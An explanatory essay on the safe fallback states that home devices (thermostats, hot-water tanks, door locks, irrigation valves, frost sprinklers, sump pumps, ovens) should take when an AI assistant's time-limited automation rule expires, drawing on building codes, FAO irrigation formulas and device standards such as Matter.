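A house without air conditioning warms along the same kind of curve, but it can become hotter than the air outside. Suppose sunshine, people and appliances add 300 W to the room that loses 50 W per degree. The room will settle 6 degrees above the outdoor temperature, or at 40 °C if it stays 34 °C outside. Starting from 24 °C, it reaches 30 °C after about 23 hours if τ is 50 hours, and after 8 hours if τ is 17. Cooler nights would slow the warming, and a large west-facing window would speed it up.

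In Urban Green Council's summer simulation, a typical detached house and an all-glass apartment reached almost 90 °F (32 °C) on the first day without power. The glass apartment later peaked above 100 °F (38 °C). Typical brick buildings stayed cooler but ended the week above 85 °F (29 °C).

Better construction helped less than it did in winter. The improved detached house still got hotter than 90 °F, although the improved brick buildings stayed below 85 °F. In *How to protect at risk communities during power outages*, an ecobee interview about real thermostat data, a researcher says some newer, better-insulated homes took four to five hours to reach 80 °F (27 °C) after the power went off, while older homes warmed faster.

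Heat doesn't become dangerous at a single temperature. WHO used 24 °C as the dividing line in its review of indoor heat because an earlier working group had found no demonstrable risk to healthy, inactive people between 18 and 24 °C. That finding doesn't show that 25 °C is dangerous. Oberg and colleagues cite a design guide that treats 30 °C as the limit for a habitable building in summer.

If a cooling rule lapses while somebody is at home, the air conditioner should keep the house below a set maximum temperature. A reasonable starting point would be 26 °C, or lower if a doctor has advised it. If the house is empty, the cooling can usually turn off, since heat doesn't burst pipes as freezing does. It should stay on if the house contains a pet or stored medicine, and the household should mention either when it creates the rule.

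Here, too, if the system is unsure whether anyone is home, it should assume someone is. Running an air conditioner unnecessarily for a day wastes some electricity, but older people are among those least likely to notice a renewal message and most likely to suffer from the heat.

### Heating in summer and cooling in winter

Many thermostats have separate modes for heating and cooling. Restoring a saved mode can be worse than restoring a stale temperature, because the thermostat may then be unable to heat or cool the house when it needs to.

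| Setting after the lease ends | Weather | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Heat to 20 °C | Heat wave | The heating stays off, but so does the cooling |
| Heat to 24 °C | Cool summer night | The heating runs, though nobody wants it |
| Cool to 24 °C | Hard frost | Neither system runs, and the house cools towards the outdoor temperature |

The bottom row is the most dangerous, even though the thermostat shows an ordinary temperature. Restoring an August snapshot in December could produce that state.

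Some apartment blocks use the same pipes for hot water in winter and chilled water in summer, so a saved radiator valve position that heated a room in January can cool it in July.

The safest fallback is a pair of temperature limits that apply all year. In an occupied home, the heating might run only below 18 °C and the cooling only above 26 °C. This requires a thermostat that switches modes automatically. If a person has to switch modes, the assistant should set the lease to end before the season changes.

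Automatic switching may waste energy if the limits are too close together. *The Impact of Climate Change*, a study of smart-thermostat data, found that households that used automatic switching responded less to temperature shocks, and their heating use stayed elevated. But the study covered everyday settings, and a fallback with an 8-degree gap between its limits would run much less often.

### The hot-water tank that misses its weekly cycle

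A lapsed hot-water rule can do harm without anyone noticing. *Legionella*, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, multiply in lukewarm water, roughly between 20 and 45 °C, and die quickly at 60 °C. To save energy, a heat pump may keep its tank at about 48 °C and heat it to 60 °C once a week to disinfect it.

Suppose an AI-written rule runs that weekly cycle. When its lease ends, the tank's own thermostat keeps the water at 48 °C, so showers feel the same. But the bottom of the tank, where cold water enters, may be much cooler, and nothing disinfects it any more. This failure is harder to notice than a cold kitchen or an unlocked door, and the first sign of it could be an illness.

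Turning the tank off is worse. In a 20 °C room, unused water in a tank with a time constant of 150 hours cools from 60 °C to 45 °C in about three days. It then takes another ten days to fall to 25 °C, and remains lukewarm after that.

The tank's own controller should therefore run the disinfection cycle, with no lease. If it can't, the rule's expiry state should be a constant 60 °C. For a 200-litre tank with that time constant, the extra 12 degrees adds about 0.45 kWh a day in standing losses, and the heat pump is less efficient at the higher temperature.

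Water at 60 °C can scald someone within seconds, so an installer should first fit valves that mix cold water into it before it reaches the taps. If the tank has missed disinfection cycles or been off for days, it should complete a full one before anybody showers.

### Cooling plants that AI ran

Large buildings have used a form of reversion for years, and data centres show why it has to be automatic. If the cooling stops in a hall with 4,000 cubic metres of air and servers drawing 1 MW, the air can warm by one degree about every five seconds. The equipment, the walls and the cold water in the pipes slow the rise, but operators still have only minutes to respond, compared with hours in a house.

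DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes an early system at Google. Every five minutes, AI in the cloud read the data centre's sensors and chose settings for the cooling plant. The local control system checked these settings before applying them. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would then return to the conventional rules that had run it before the AI and could still run it alone.

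Luo and colleagues later tested a similar approach in two commercial buildings with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%, and the conventional controls could again take over the plant. More recently, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports savings of 14 to 21% in 2,000 hours of tests at a working data centre, with no safety violations.

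The savings are weak evidence of how well a handover works, since a plant could save energy for months without ever needing one. A house whose only heating schedule came from an assistant has no conventional rules to return to.

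## Should a door end up locked or unlocked?

A front door should usually end up locked to people outside and free to open from inside. Many ordinary locks allow both, so a designer rarely has to choose between keeping burglars out and letting residents escape a fire. Making sure the door is still locked the next night is harder, because people will have gone in and out and the expired automation will no longer lock it.

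### Fail-safe, fail-secure and free to leave

A fail-safe electric lock is unlocked when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock is locked. According to *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022), from the door hardware website iDigHardware, both terms usually describe the outside of the door. Most products of either type let people leave. Fail-secure locks are much more common where the electronics only control entry, because a fail-safe lock on an outside door would let anyone in during a power cut.

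These labels don't cover what happens when a lease ends, because the power stays on. Suppose an AI-written rule unlocks a shop each morning by powering a fail-secure lock, and locks it at 18:00 by cutting the power. If the lease ends at 14:00, the lock keeps its power and the shop stays unlocked all night.

Fire rules govern whether people can open the door from inside. The International Building Code's *Means of Egress* (2021) chapter requires exit doors to open from inside "without the use of a key or special knowledge or effort". A small home may still have a deadbolt or chain if people inside can open it without a key or tool. The 2024 edition clarifies that doors with electronic access control must also allow free exit or meet extra rules for special locks, according to iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026). The code is a model that US states and cities adopt, often with changes.

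In England and Wales, *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005* forbids locking an emergency door in a way that stops people from opening it easily and immediately. London Fire Brigade's *Security Doors and Other Security Measures for Premises* (2022) adds that keeping the key in a glass-fronted box beside a fire escape door isn't good enough. For private homes, the brigade can only recommend its standards.

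A lock with a handle or knob that always works from inside meets both needs. The assistant should ask how the door opens from inside before writing any rule that locks it, and somebody should try the door while it is locked.

### Care homes, children and double-keyed locks

Some people may be in danger if they can leave freely, such as a care-home resident with dementia who might walk out on a winter night. The International Building Code allows certain care facilities to lock residents in when their clinical needs require it, but all clinical staff must be able to unlock the doors at all times. According to iDigHardware, these locks must also allow exit when the power fails.

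If only an AI-written rule kept a facility's door locked, a confused resident could get out when the rule expired. Locking the door permanently could trap that resident in a fire. The facility's own system should control the lock, with a separate emergency release, and an assistant's lease should affect neither.

An easy handle that lets an adult escape may also let a toddler out. The building code allows locks used only for security to be installed at any height, so a household might fit a keyless bolt above the toddler's reach. Everyone else who may need to escape, including an older child left at home alone, must be able to reach it. The bolt has no lease that could expire, unlike a rule that locks the door electronically.

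A double-keyed lock needs a key on both sides. Locking it can trap people who can't find the key, while leaving it unlocked lets anyone in. A household should replace such a lock before letting an assistant control the door. Some locks with two keyholes still allow free exit, according to Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, so counting keyholes isn't a reliable way to identify a double-keyed lock.

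The building code also lets some shops, offices and places of worship have a main door that needs a key to unlock from inside. A sign must say that the door is to remain unlocked while the space is occupied. Locking this door automatically when the lease expires could trap someone working late, so a person has to check the building first.

### When access lapses and when protection lapses

An assistant might manage a nightly timer, automatic relocking, guest codes and the response to a fire alarm. Their leases need different endings:

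| What lapses | Result if nothing else acts | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| A nightly lock timer | The door stays as the last person left it | Another timer keeps locking the door each night |
| A rule that relocks the door after each use | The door stays unlocked after the next person unlocks it | The lock's own timer takes over |
| A guest's access code | The code may keep working after the guest leaves | The code stops working |
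| A rule that unlocks the doors on a fire alarm | The doors stay locked in the next fire | A separate system still unlocks them |

The guest's code grants access, so it should stop working when the lease expires. Ending the rule that created the code may not be enough, because the code can stay in the lock. Software has to either delete the code or set an end date when creating it.

The other three rules protect people or property, and that protection shouldn't end without notice. It usually requires leaving the door locked from outside, but the fire-alarm rule protects people by unlocking doors. A general instruction to "lock everything when a lease ends" would therefore be wrong.

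The London Fire Brigade accepts centrally controlled magnetic or motorised locks on fire exits only if they unlock when the power fails and when the fire alarm sounds, and have a manual switch nearby. The 2024 International Building Code requires electric stairwell locks to unlock on an alarm, a power failure or a signal from emergency staff, according to iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* (2012, since updated). An AI-written rule shouldn't be the only thing that unlocks these doors in an emergency.

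In a house whose door always opens from inside, a rule that unlocks it when a smoke alarm sounds mainly helps rescuers get in. If the rule lapsed, they could be delayed, but nobody would be trapped. In a block of flats, such a rule should unlock the entry door without holding it open. These doors typically have to close and latch in a fire to hold back smoke and flames for 20 minutes, as iDigHardware explains.

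### A guest or carer in the cold

Suppose a guest's door code expires at 11:00, and at 10:30 the guest goes for a short walk in −10 °C weather, leaving their phone and medicine inside. Ending the code on time protects the next guest but locks this one out if they return after 11:00.

The system should warn both the guest and the host, and provide a phone number that works without the app. It could also allow one last entry before noon and tell the host when the guest uses it.

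A carer's code is harder to classify. Suppose it expires at midnight, and at 08:00 the carer arrives to help someone who can't get to the door. The code gives the carer access, but it also protects the person inside. If losing the code could hurt someone, the household should treat it as protective, even though it looks like a guest's code in the app.

If nobody answers the renewal request, the code could keep working for 14 days, but only between 07:30 and 09:30, while the system escalates the request to other people. The code would then be usable for 28 hours instead of 336. These times are an example, and a carer who comes at night would need different ones.

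When a household dismisses a carer or a partner moves out, however, their code should stop at once, with no grace period.

### The lease that ends at 14:00

A family has a rule that locks the front door at 23:00. The rule's lease ends at 14:00, while the door is unlocked and somebody is in the garden. Nothing visible happens then, but at 23:00 the door stays unlocked and the family goes to sleep.

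| What the system does at 14:00 | Door at 23:00 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts to having no rule | Unlocked unless somebody locks it | The family may have stopped checking |
| Freezes the lock | Unlocked unless somebody locks it | The same |
| Locks the door once | Unlocked if somebody has used it and not relocked it | The person in the garden may be locked out |
| Leaves a relock timer running in the lock | Locked if the door is closed and the lock works | The door also relocks during the day |

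Before the rule existed, somebody probably locked the door by hand each night. After months of automatic locking, removing the rule doesn't bring that habit back. Restoring a snapshot could be worse, because it might unlock an empty house. The end of a lease should never unlock a door just to restore an old state.

A relock timer locks the door after every unlocking, unlike a single lock command. Matter, a common standard for household devices, has a setting called AutoRelockTime, the number of seconds a lock waits after unlocking before it locks again. A value of zero turns the timer off. Matter's reference code, copied on BoxMatrix's *door lock server* page, applies the delay to unlocking from any source and runs the countdown in the lock's own software, so the timer can keep working when the assistant or the internet connection fails.

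The auto-lock delay is like a thermostat's setpoint because the lock keeps acting on it after the assistant's rule is gone. The assistant should turn it on and test it before the lease ends, and nothing should reset it to zero at expiry. The countdown starts when somebody unlocks the door, so a door that is already unlocked may need one separate command to lock it. The system should warn anyone outside before sending that command.

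A relock timer can also lock out someone who takes out the rubbish without a key. A family that wants the door unlocked during the day could instead put the 23:00 rule on a local controller, with no lease, as the door's baseline. Either way, residents need a key or keypad code that doesn't expire with any automation.

Setting one value may also be easier for an assistant than writing a schedule. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 language models in simulated homes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest overall, completed up to 95% of simple control tasks but at most 71% of tasks that required a scheduled or triggered rule. Newer models may do better.

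Not every lock has the relock setting. Pigweed's *AutoRelockTime attribute of the Door Lock cluster as optional in the XML* records a software change that marks it as optional, and users in a SmartThings forum thread, *Matter Door Lock in SmartThings App*, found that only some locks could use it through that platform. Other locks have their own version, such as the Latch R, which relocks after 5 or 10 seconds according to DOOR's *Relock Configurations*. A person has to be at the door to change the delay over Bluetooth, so a remote assistant can't change it by mistake.

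For a single visit, the unlock command can include a time limit. Google provides a Matter command that unlocks a door for a chosen number of seconds, after which the door relocks automatically. Like the two-hour limit on the heater's plug, this works even if the lease ends first.

### A bolt thrown while the door is open

A lock can extend its bolt while the door is open. The app may then show "locked" even though anyone can walk in, and the extended bolt can hit the frame when somebody tries to close the door. The family may not notice if they have gone to bed or left the house.

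A door sensor can prevent the lock from engaging while the door is open. Master Lock's *D1000 Auto-Relock Feature* describes a deadbolt that uses such a sensor to time its relocking, with a delay of 4 to 255 seconds. A Matter lock may not have a sensor, so the assistant should check for one before relying on automatic locking. If the door is open when the lease ends, the system should tell someone, wait for the door to close and then lock it.

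A sensor on the door doesn't show whether the bolt has moved all the way. Security Sales & Integration's *Smart Lock Lessons from the Field* describes a lock that reported "unlocked" while its bolt still stuck out far enough to hold the door shut. Some locks register the bolt as moved once the motor has run for its allotted time. Someone should therefore close the door, let it lock and try to open it from both sides before the household relies on a fallback.

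### What people expect the lock to do

People may also misjudge whether a door has locked itself. Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015), in *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, describe a lock with four features, listed here from highest to lowest priority:

- Keypad control locks or unlocks the door on request, and its command lasts one minute.
- Intruder defence keeps the door locked while sensors behind the house detect a possible intruder.
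- Hands-free entry unlocks the door for three minutes when a resident's car arrives.
- Night lock keeps the door locked during set hours.

As with BACnet's priority slots, the highest-priority active command controls the lock. If there is none, the lock stays as it is instead of going to a default. If someone unlocks the door with the keypad at night, the night lock relocks it a minute later. During the day, the door stays unlocked after that minute because no other feature is commanding it to lock.

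If the lease on the night lock ended, a door unlocked at 23:30 would likewise stay unlocked after the minute was up. Zave and colleagues suggest that households wanting more protection add a lowest-priority feature that always calls for the door to be locked.

Ending a higher-priority rule can even unlock the door. In one of their examples, the intruder defence blocks a hands-free unlock as a resident arrives home. The resident walks to the back of the house and finds that the "intruder" is a squirrel. When the alert clears, the blocked request unlocks the front door, but the resident thinks it is still locked. Ending the intruder rule's lease during those three minutes would have the same effect. Zave and colleagues recommend cancelling a manual request as soon as another feature blocks it. Software should also cancel any blocked manual requests before ending a lease.

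In the pilot study, 20 employees of a large US company read a 350-word manual about the lock. For each of 20 scenarios, they predicted whether the door would be locked, explained why, and said what they would want. Their predictions were correct 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the lock nearly always did what most of them wanted. When asked how they would explain the system to a guest staying for a week, they most often said that the keypad always works, which is the guarantee a guest locked out in the snow needs.

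Yarosh and Zave's *Locked or Not?* (2017) used qualitative methods to look more closely at people's mistakes. Participants again predicted the lock's state in various scenarios, this time by applying three rules to four features. Yarosh writes in *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* that nobody answered every question correctly. The question in that title is about someone who drives home and is still carrying in shopping five minutes later. In the daytime, the door is still unlocked under the 2015 design, because the three-minute command has ended but nothing has locked the door.

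(The 87% probably comes from a different group than the pilot, since 17 of 20 people would be 85% and 18 would be 90%.)

Yarosh thinks people expect an automatic lock to err on the side of keeping the door locked. If so, freezing the lock when a lease ends would be dangerous, because people would assume the door had locked itself and have no reason to check. However, the participants only answered questions about the lock, and people who lived with one might learn from experience. A message at 14:00 should say "The front door will not lock itself tonight" rather than "Your automation has expired", which leaves the family to work out what will happen to the door.

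### The update that disabled LockState's locks

A timer inside the lock still depends on the lock's software. On 7 August 2017, LockState, whose locks many Airbnb hosts used, sent a faulty update to some of those locks, according to IBTimes UK's *Airbnb guests locked out as 'fatal' software update cripples hundreds*. The update was meant for a different model, and the affected locks could no longer receive a repair update over the internet, CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017) reported.

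About 500 customers lost their locks' connected functions. Gizmodo's *Smart Locks Used by Airbnb Get Bricked by Software Update* reported that about 8% of the devices that received the update failed. Customers could send in the back of the lock for a repair that took 5 to 7 days, or wait 14 to 18 days for a replacement.

Reports differ on what the locks could still do. CE Pro wrote that they could not be locked, but Ilascu (2017), in *Smart Locks Receive Bad Update; Hundreds Taken Offline*, wrote that they could only be used mechanically. The International Business Times also reported that physical keys still worked. Perhaps the electronic locking failed but the key could still turn the bolt.

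Even the fastest repair would have left a household without automatic locking for several nights. Residents therefore need a key that works from outside, and somebody nearby should have a spare. The system should also warn residents if the lock stops responding, because any relock timer inside it may have stopped too.

If a host relies on a server to delete a guest code at the end of a stay, a lock that has lost contact with the server may also keep accepting the code. Storing the end date in the lock avoids this, as long as the lock's clock is right. If the clock resets after a battery change, the lock should refuse temporary codes until someone corrects the time, but residents' codes and keys should still work.

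## Should water stop or keep flowing?

For most gardens and fields, the irrigation valve should close when the lease ends. An open valve can cause a flood within hours, while a crop in ordinary soil usually has days before it suffers. A small watering programme on a local controller can keep the plants alive until somebody decides what to do. Water should keep flowing for plants with very little soil, and for equipment such as frost sprinklers and sump pumps, because stopping it would cause the damage.

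### Eight hours with the valve open

Suppose a garden valve passes 15 litres a minute, and an AI-written rule opens it from 05:00 to 05:20 each day. Each watering uses 300 litres. One litre spread over a square metre makes a layer 1 mm deep, so a 50 m² bed gets 6 mm.

If the lease ends at 05:10 and nobody notices the running water until 13:10, another

15 × 60 × 8 = 7,200 litres

comes out. That is 144 mm over the bed, or 24 days' worth of watering. Most of it would run off or drain below the roots, taking nutrients with it. In a closed 40 m² basement, the same water would stand 18 cm deep.

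A leak alert may come far too late. With a 72-hour wait like Dropcountr's, this valve would release 64,800 litres first.

### How many days a crop can wait

Soil stores water, so a crop can do without irrigation for a while. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a standard way to estimate how long in 1998, in a guide known as FAO-56. One of its chapters, FAO's *Soil water availability*, gives two equations:

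TAW = 1000 (θ_FC − θ_WP) · Z_r

RAW = p · TAW

- TAW is the total available water, in millimetres, that the roots can extract.
- θ_FC is the field capacity, the fraction of the soil's volume that is water once a wet, well-drained soil has stopped draining.
- θ_WP is the wilting point, the fraction that is water when plants wilt permanently.
- Z_r is the depth of the roots in metres, and the 1000 converts metres to millimetres.
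- p is the fraction of the total that the crop can use before it becomes stressed.
- RAW is the readily available water, in millimetres, that this fraction amounts to.

Dividing RAW by the crop's daily water use gives the number of days until stress begins. Suppose the bed has a field capacity of 0.22, a wilting point of 0.10 and roots 0.5 m deep. With p at 0.5 and a crop that uses 6 mm a day,

TAW = 1000 × (0.22 − 0.10) × 0.5 = 60 mm

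RAW = 0.5 × 60 = 30 mm

days to stress = 30 / 6 = 5.

Hot weather shortens this because the crop uses more water each day and becomes stressed at a higher soil moisture. FAO lowers p by 0.04 for each millimetre of daily use above 5, so a more careful estimate uses p = 0.46 and gives 4.6 days.

The crop and the soil make a larger difference. FAO works out the readily available water for three full-grown crops, and at 6 mm a day without rain it would last this long:

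| Crop | Loamy sand | Silt | Silty clay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions | 1.8 days | 3.3 days | 2.3 days |
| Tomatoes | 4.8 days | 9 days | 6.3 days |
| Maize | 9.8 days | 18.7 days | 13.2 days |

These counts all start from fully watered soil, but a lease may not end just after a watering. If the rule watered the example bed every four days and lapsed just before the next watering, the crop would already have used 24 of its 30 mm, leaving one day's supply. A designer should therefore count from the driest point in the watering cycle.

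Stress also builds gradually. Once the crop has used up the readily available water, FAO multiplies its normal water use by a stress coefficient,

K_s = (TAW − D_r) / ((1 − p) · TAW),

where D_r is the number of millimetres missing from the root zone. In the example bed, K_s is 0.8 on the seventh day without water and about 0.4 on the tenth, so by then the crop takes up less than half the water it normally would.

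The coefficient measures water use, not the value of the harvest. According to the Government of Ontario's *Effects of dry conditions on the tomato plant*, tomato plants short of water set fewer and smaller fruit, although it generally tastes better. Drought matters most during flowering, fruit set and fruit sizing, so an assistant that knows the crop's stage could give an earlier warning in those weeks.

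FAO has since launched a second edition of the guide. According to agrometeorologia.it's *FAO Irrigation and Drainage Paper 56*, it refines the estimates of crop water use, so a farmer should take current values from the new edition.

### Pots and greenhouses

A plant in a small container may need water within hours instead of days. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of irrigation scheduling on the yield and irrigation water productivity*, grew cucumbers in slabs of coconut fibre in a Beijing greenhouse. Depending on the schedule and the stage of the harvest, the system watered the plants 5 to 14 times a day and gave each one 0.85 to 2.03 litres a day.

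The layout suggests that four plants shared each 16-litre slab, or 4 litres of fibre per plant. *Root Zone Sensors for Irrigation Management in Intensive Agriculture* (Pardossi, Incrocci and colleagues, 2009) puts the available water in soilless materials at 7 to 35% of their volume. Each plant would then have 0.28 to 1.4 litres in reserve. In two of the schedules, plants used about 1.6 litres a day early in the harvest. If they used that water evenly over 12 hours of daylight, the reserve would last between two and ten hours.

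HortiDaily's *make the right choice and use of your water buffer*, which comes from a supplier, describes a commercial tomato grower with 8.5 litres of growing material per square metre. Even if 35% of that volume is available water, it amounts to only 3 mm, a tenth of the readily available water in the example bed.

The nutrient film technique grows plants such as lettuce with their roots in a shallow stream of water and fertiliser, so they have almost no reserve of water if the flow stops. Nelson, Langellotto and Nackley (2025) warn in *Hydro hints* that a pump failure or power cut can make the plants wilt immediately. Hochmuth, in *Irrigation of Greenhouse Vegetables*, recommends cycling the pump with rests of only 5 to 10 minutes. The rests also matter, because roots that stay submerged run short of oxygen. When a lease ends, the pump should keep cycling on its own timer, since leaving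 it permanently on or off could harm the crop.

Some pots dry out more slowly. In *Less water, same buds*, indoor cannabis plants took about 140 hours without water to wilt strongly, even though their pots started at only 60 to 80% of capacity. *Plant performance on Mediterranean green roofs* shows how much the growing material matters. Two days after their last watering, sage plants in one combination of material and watering treatment had lost about half their stomatal conductance, a measure of how freely water vapour escapes from the leaves. Plants in the other three combinations had lost no more than about 10%.

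An assistant can't tell from the word "tomatoes" whether the plants can go nine days without water or only a few hours. It should ask what they are growing in before it accepts "closed" as the expiry state. If nobody knows, the grower can skip one watering while somebody is there to watch the plants.

### Valves that close by themselves

Many irrigation systems use normally closed solenoid valves. Current in a coil lifts a plunger, which lets water through. When the current stops, a spring pushes the plunger back and closes the valve. If the hub, the controller and the valve all lose power together, the water stops.

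The power stays on when a lease lapses, though, as with an electric lock, so a valve whose coil is switched on stays open. Battery-powered timers often use a latching valve instead, which needs one pulse of current to open and another to close. If the battery dies while the valve is open, the water keeps running. Grit can also hold either kind of valve open.

A time limit on each opening deals directly with a lapsed lease. Matter, the household device standard that includes the relock timer for doors, has a similar setting for valves. Under the rules reproduced in Matter.js, an open-source version of the standard, a command to open the valve can include an OpenDuration in seconds. The valve counts down from that number and must close at zero. With an OpenDuration of 1,200 seconds, the garden valve, if opened at 05:00, would close at 05:20 even if the lease had ended at 05:10 and the hub had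 failed at 05:15.

A separate setting, DefaultOpenDuration, applies when a command doesn't include a duration. It should never be empty (null) on a garden valve, because the valve would then stay open until a person or another automation closed it. As the rules are worded, a command that explicitly sets the duration to null would also open the valve with no limit, even if the default is sensible. The local controller should reject such commands from an assistant.

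The limit works only if the valve can close. Matter lets a valve report faults, such as a blockage or a leak, and the system should pass these reports on to a person. Pigweed hosts a Matter test that opens a valve for 5 seconds, waits 6 seconds and checks the result. A household can run a similar test by opening the valve with a one-minute limit, unplugging the hub and watching whether the water stops. Google lets apps read a valve's default duration and planned closing time, so an assistant could check both before writing a rule.

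### A smaller watering programme

Closing the valve prevents a flood, but the crop still needs water. The local controller should therefore store a minimal watering programme that has no lease and limits how long the valve stays open each time.

In the example bed, half the normal watering would be ten minutes a day, or 3 mm. The crop uses 6 mm, so the soil would lose 3 mm a day instead of 6, and stress would begin after ten days instead of five. The plants would then use less water as the soil dried, until their use matched the 3 mm they received. By FAO's formula, this happens when K_s is 0.5. The harvest would suffer, but the crop would probably survive much longer than it would with no water. (The estimate leaves out rain and assumes that all the water reaches the roots.)

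The extra days also shorten the notice the owner needs. If the owner might be out of reach for 14 days, the notice period must exceed nine days without the programme, but only four with it. A greenhouse with a few hours' reserve gains very little this way, so its local controller should run the full watering schedule and the assistant should only adjust it.

The programme needs its own end date, such as the expected harvest date, or it may water bare soil in November. A person should choose that date when the assistant creates the rule.

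### Sprinklers on a frosty night

Fruit growers sometimes spray their orchards with water to keep the blossom from freezing. If an AI-written rule runs the sprinklers, closing the valve when the rule's lease expires could ruin the crop.

FAO's frost-protection manual explains why spraying cold plants with water can keep them warm. A kilogram of water gives off 83.7 kilojoules (kJ) as it cools from 20 °C to 0 °C, and another 334.5 kJ as it freezes. As long as the ice on a bud is still wet, the bud stays at about 0 °C. Spraying enough water evenly can protect plants down to an air temperature of about −7 °C.

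Each kilogram of water that evaporates at 0 °C removes 2,501 kJ, so about six kilograms have to cool and freeze to replace that heat. More has to freeze to replace the heat that the plants would lose anyway on a cold night. The buds cool again between passes of the sprinkler, which is why FAO recommends wetting them every 30 to 60 seconds.

If the sprinklers stop, evaporation continues but the heat from freezing does not. According to UC ANR (2010), the University of California's farm advisory service, a wet plant can then cool to the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce in the surrounding air. In dry air, this limit can be several degrees below the air temperature, so stopping early can leave the crop worse off than if nobody had sprayed it.

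Spraying can pause briefly with the right equipment. *Reasons of sprinkler freezing and rotational irrigation for frost protection* describes a trial in tea plantations at −4 °C. Alternating three minutes of spraying with six minutes off kept the leaves at about −1 °C and used a third of the water that continuous spraying would. This still leaves only minutes to respond when a rule lapses.

Snyder (2000), in *FP001 Quick Answer*, advises growers to keep the sprinklers on, even in sunshine, until the wet-bulb temperature is above the crop's critical damage temperature. An air temperature above freezing isn't enough to show that the danger has passed. In FAO's table, when the dew point (a measure of how dry the air is) is −8 °C, air at 0.9 °C has a wet-bulb temperature of −2 °C and has to warm to 4.1 °C before its wet-bulb temperature reaches 0 °C.

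If the lease ends during a frost, the sprinklers should keep running until the wet-bulb temperature upwind of the orchard rises above 0 °C. This is more cautious than stopping at the critical temperature. FAO says to use critical temperatures with care because buds and air are often at different temperatures. The local controller needs its own humidity and temperature sensors, since no fixed shutoff time would be safe.

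Several protections that suit a garden would be dangerous when water is being sprayed to protect crops from frost. A 20-minute OpenDuration would stop the water in the middle of the frost. A normally closed valve would do the same in a power cut, and the pump would probably stop too. A limit on the total volume could also end the spraying too early. One of FAO's recommended rates for grapevines at −5 °C is 633 litres a minute per hectare, which is about 304,000 litres per hectare over eight hours.

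The lease should end after the last likely frost of spring. If it lapses earlier while the sprinklers are off, the controller should start them on a cold night only if it can keep them running until morning. The FAO warns that too little water in windy conditions can do more damage than none. A grower who can't rely on the water supply may be better off with another form of frost protection.

### Water for animals

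A drinking trough usually has a float valve, which lets water in when the level drops and closes when the trough is full. The valve works without further commands, so the supply to the trough should stay open when a lease ends.

How soon a closed water supply harms cattle depends on the trough and the herd. Suppose 20 cattle drink 60 litres each on a warm day, or 1,200 litres altogether. A full 600-litre trough would last them half a day. They may drink much more in hot weather, and a trough that was half empty when the supply closed would run dry sooner.

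If the supply stays open, the float valve could stick and the trough could overflow. At 15 litres a minute, that would again waste 7,200 litres in eight hours. In a field, this usually does less harm than leaving animals without water, and a drain beside the trough can reduce the harm. An alarm for unusually low or high water levels would detect both failures, but somebody still has to visit the animals.

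### Sump pumps

A sump pump removes water from a pit under a basement, so stopping it can flood the basement. If the pit has room for 60 litres above its normal level and groundwater enters at 10 litres a minute, the pit overflows six minutes after the pump stops. A notice sent when the pump stops would not give a person enough time to prevent it.

Most sump pumps have a float switch that turns them on and off as the water rises and falls. A smart plug that powers the pump should therefore stay on when the lease ends. The danger may come from a rule that seems unrelated to flooding, such as "turn off everything in the basement at night to save electricity". If that rule lapsed at 02:00, the pump would have no power until somebody turned the plug back on.

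Running dry can damage a pump that has no float switch, so the pump needs a local level control before an assistant gets access to its plug. It is better to keep pumps off smart plugs, with or without a float switch.

### Fire sprinklers and leak shutoffs

The water supply to fire sprinklers should stay open, and an assistant should have no authority to close it. Flooding is unlikely because the sprinkler heads hold the water back until heat opens them. If a plumber closes the supply for a repair, it shouldn't reopen automatically after two hours, because the pipe may still be in pieces. A reminder should go to the plumber and the building's manager, and escalate until one of them confirms that the water is back on.

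A leak-shutoff valve sits on a building's main supply and closes when a sensor detects a leak. If a lease ends while the valve is closed, returning it to its normal open state would restart the leak. The valve should stay closed until someone has found the leak and reopened the valve by hand.

If the valve is open when the lease ends, it should usually stay open so that the household has water. But the rule that would have closed it during a leak ends with the lease, and because taps and showers still work, nobody notices until the next leak. The valve's own controller should therefore keep responding to the leak sensors without a lease, much as a lock's own timer can keep relocking a door.

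The valve should therefore stay in its current position, open or closed, as long as leak detection continues. If the fire sprinklers draw from the same main, their flow could trigger a shutoff valve upstream of them, as a burst pipe would, and cut off the water during a fire. The installer should put the valve on the branch that serves the taps and appliances, after the pipe to the sprinklers splits off.

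## What about appliances that heat, move or keep something alive?

The safe expiry state for an appliance depends on whether starting it or stopping it would do more harm. The end of a lease should never turn an oven on or a freezer off. With a car charger, either mistake usually just costs money or delays a trip.

### An oven that comes back on

At 18:00 one evening, while dinner is roasting, somebody asks an assistant to turn the oven off at 21:00 every night for a fortnight because a forgetful relative is staying. The software saves a snapshot of the oven's current state, "on, 200 °C", so that it can restore it when the lease ends. Two weeks later, at 18:00, it does so, and the oven heats up with a plastic chopping board inside and nobody in the kitchen.

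The rule could only turn the oven off, but ending the rule turned the oven on. Software should therefore never switch a cooking appliance back on when a lease ends. If the oven is off at that point, it should stay off. If a person has started it by hand, the end of the lease shouldn't affect it. If the automation started it, the command should have had its own time limit, so that the oven stops when the cooking time is up.

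Many connected ovens would refuse the restored command. Home Connect's *Remote start* describes how one platform for household appliances limits remote starting, partly because children may get past a safety lock and pets may be trapped inside a machine:

| Appliance | What has to happen before a remote start |
|---|---|
| Coffee machine, fridge, cooker hood, robot vacuum | Nothing, once somebody has paired it with the app |
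| Oven | Somebody presses a button on the oven each time |
| Washing machine, dishwasher, dryer | Somebody presses a button each time, and opening the door cancels it |
| Hob | The platform doesn't permit remote starting |

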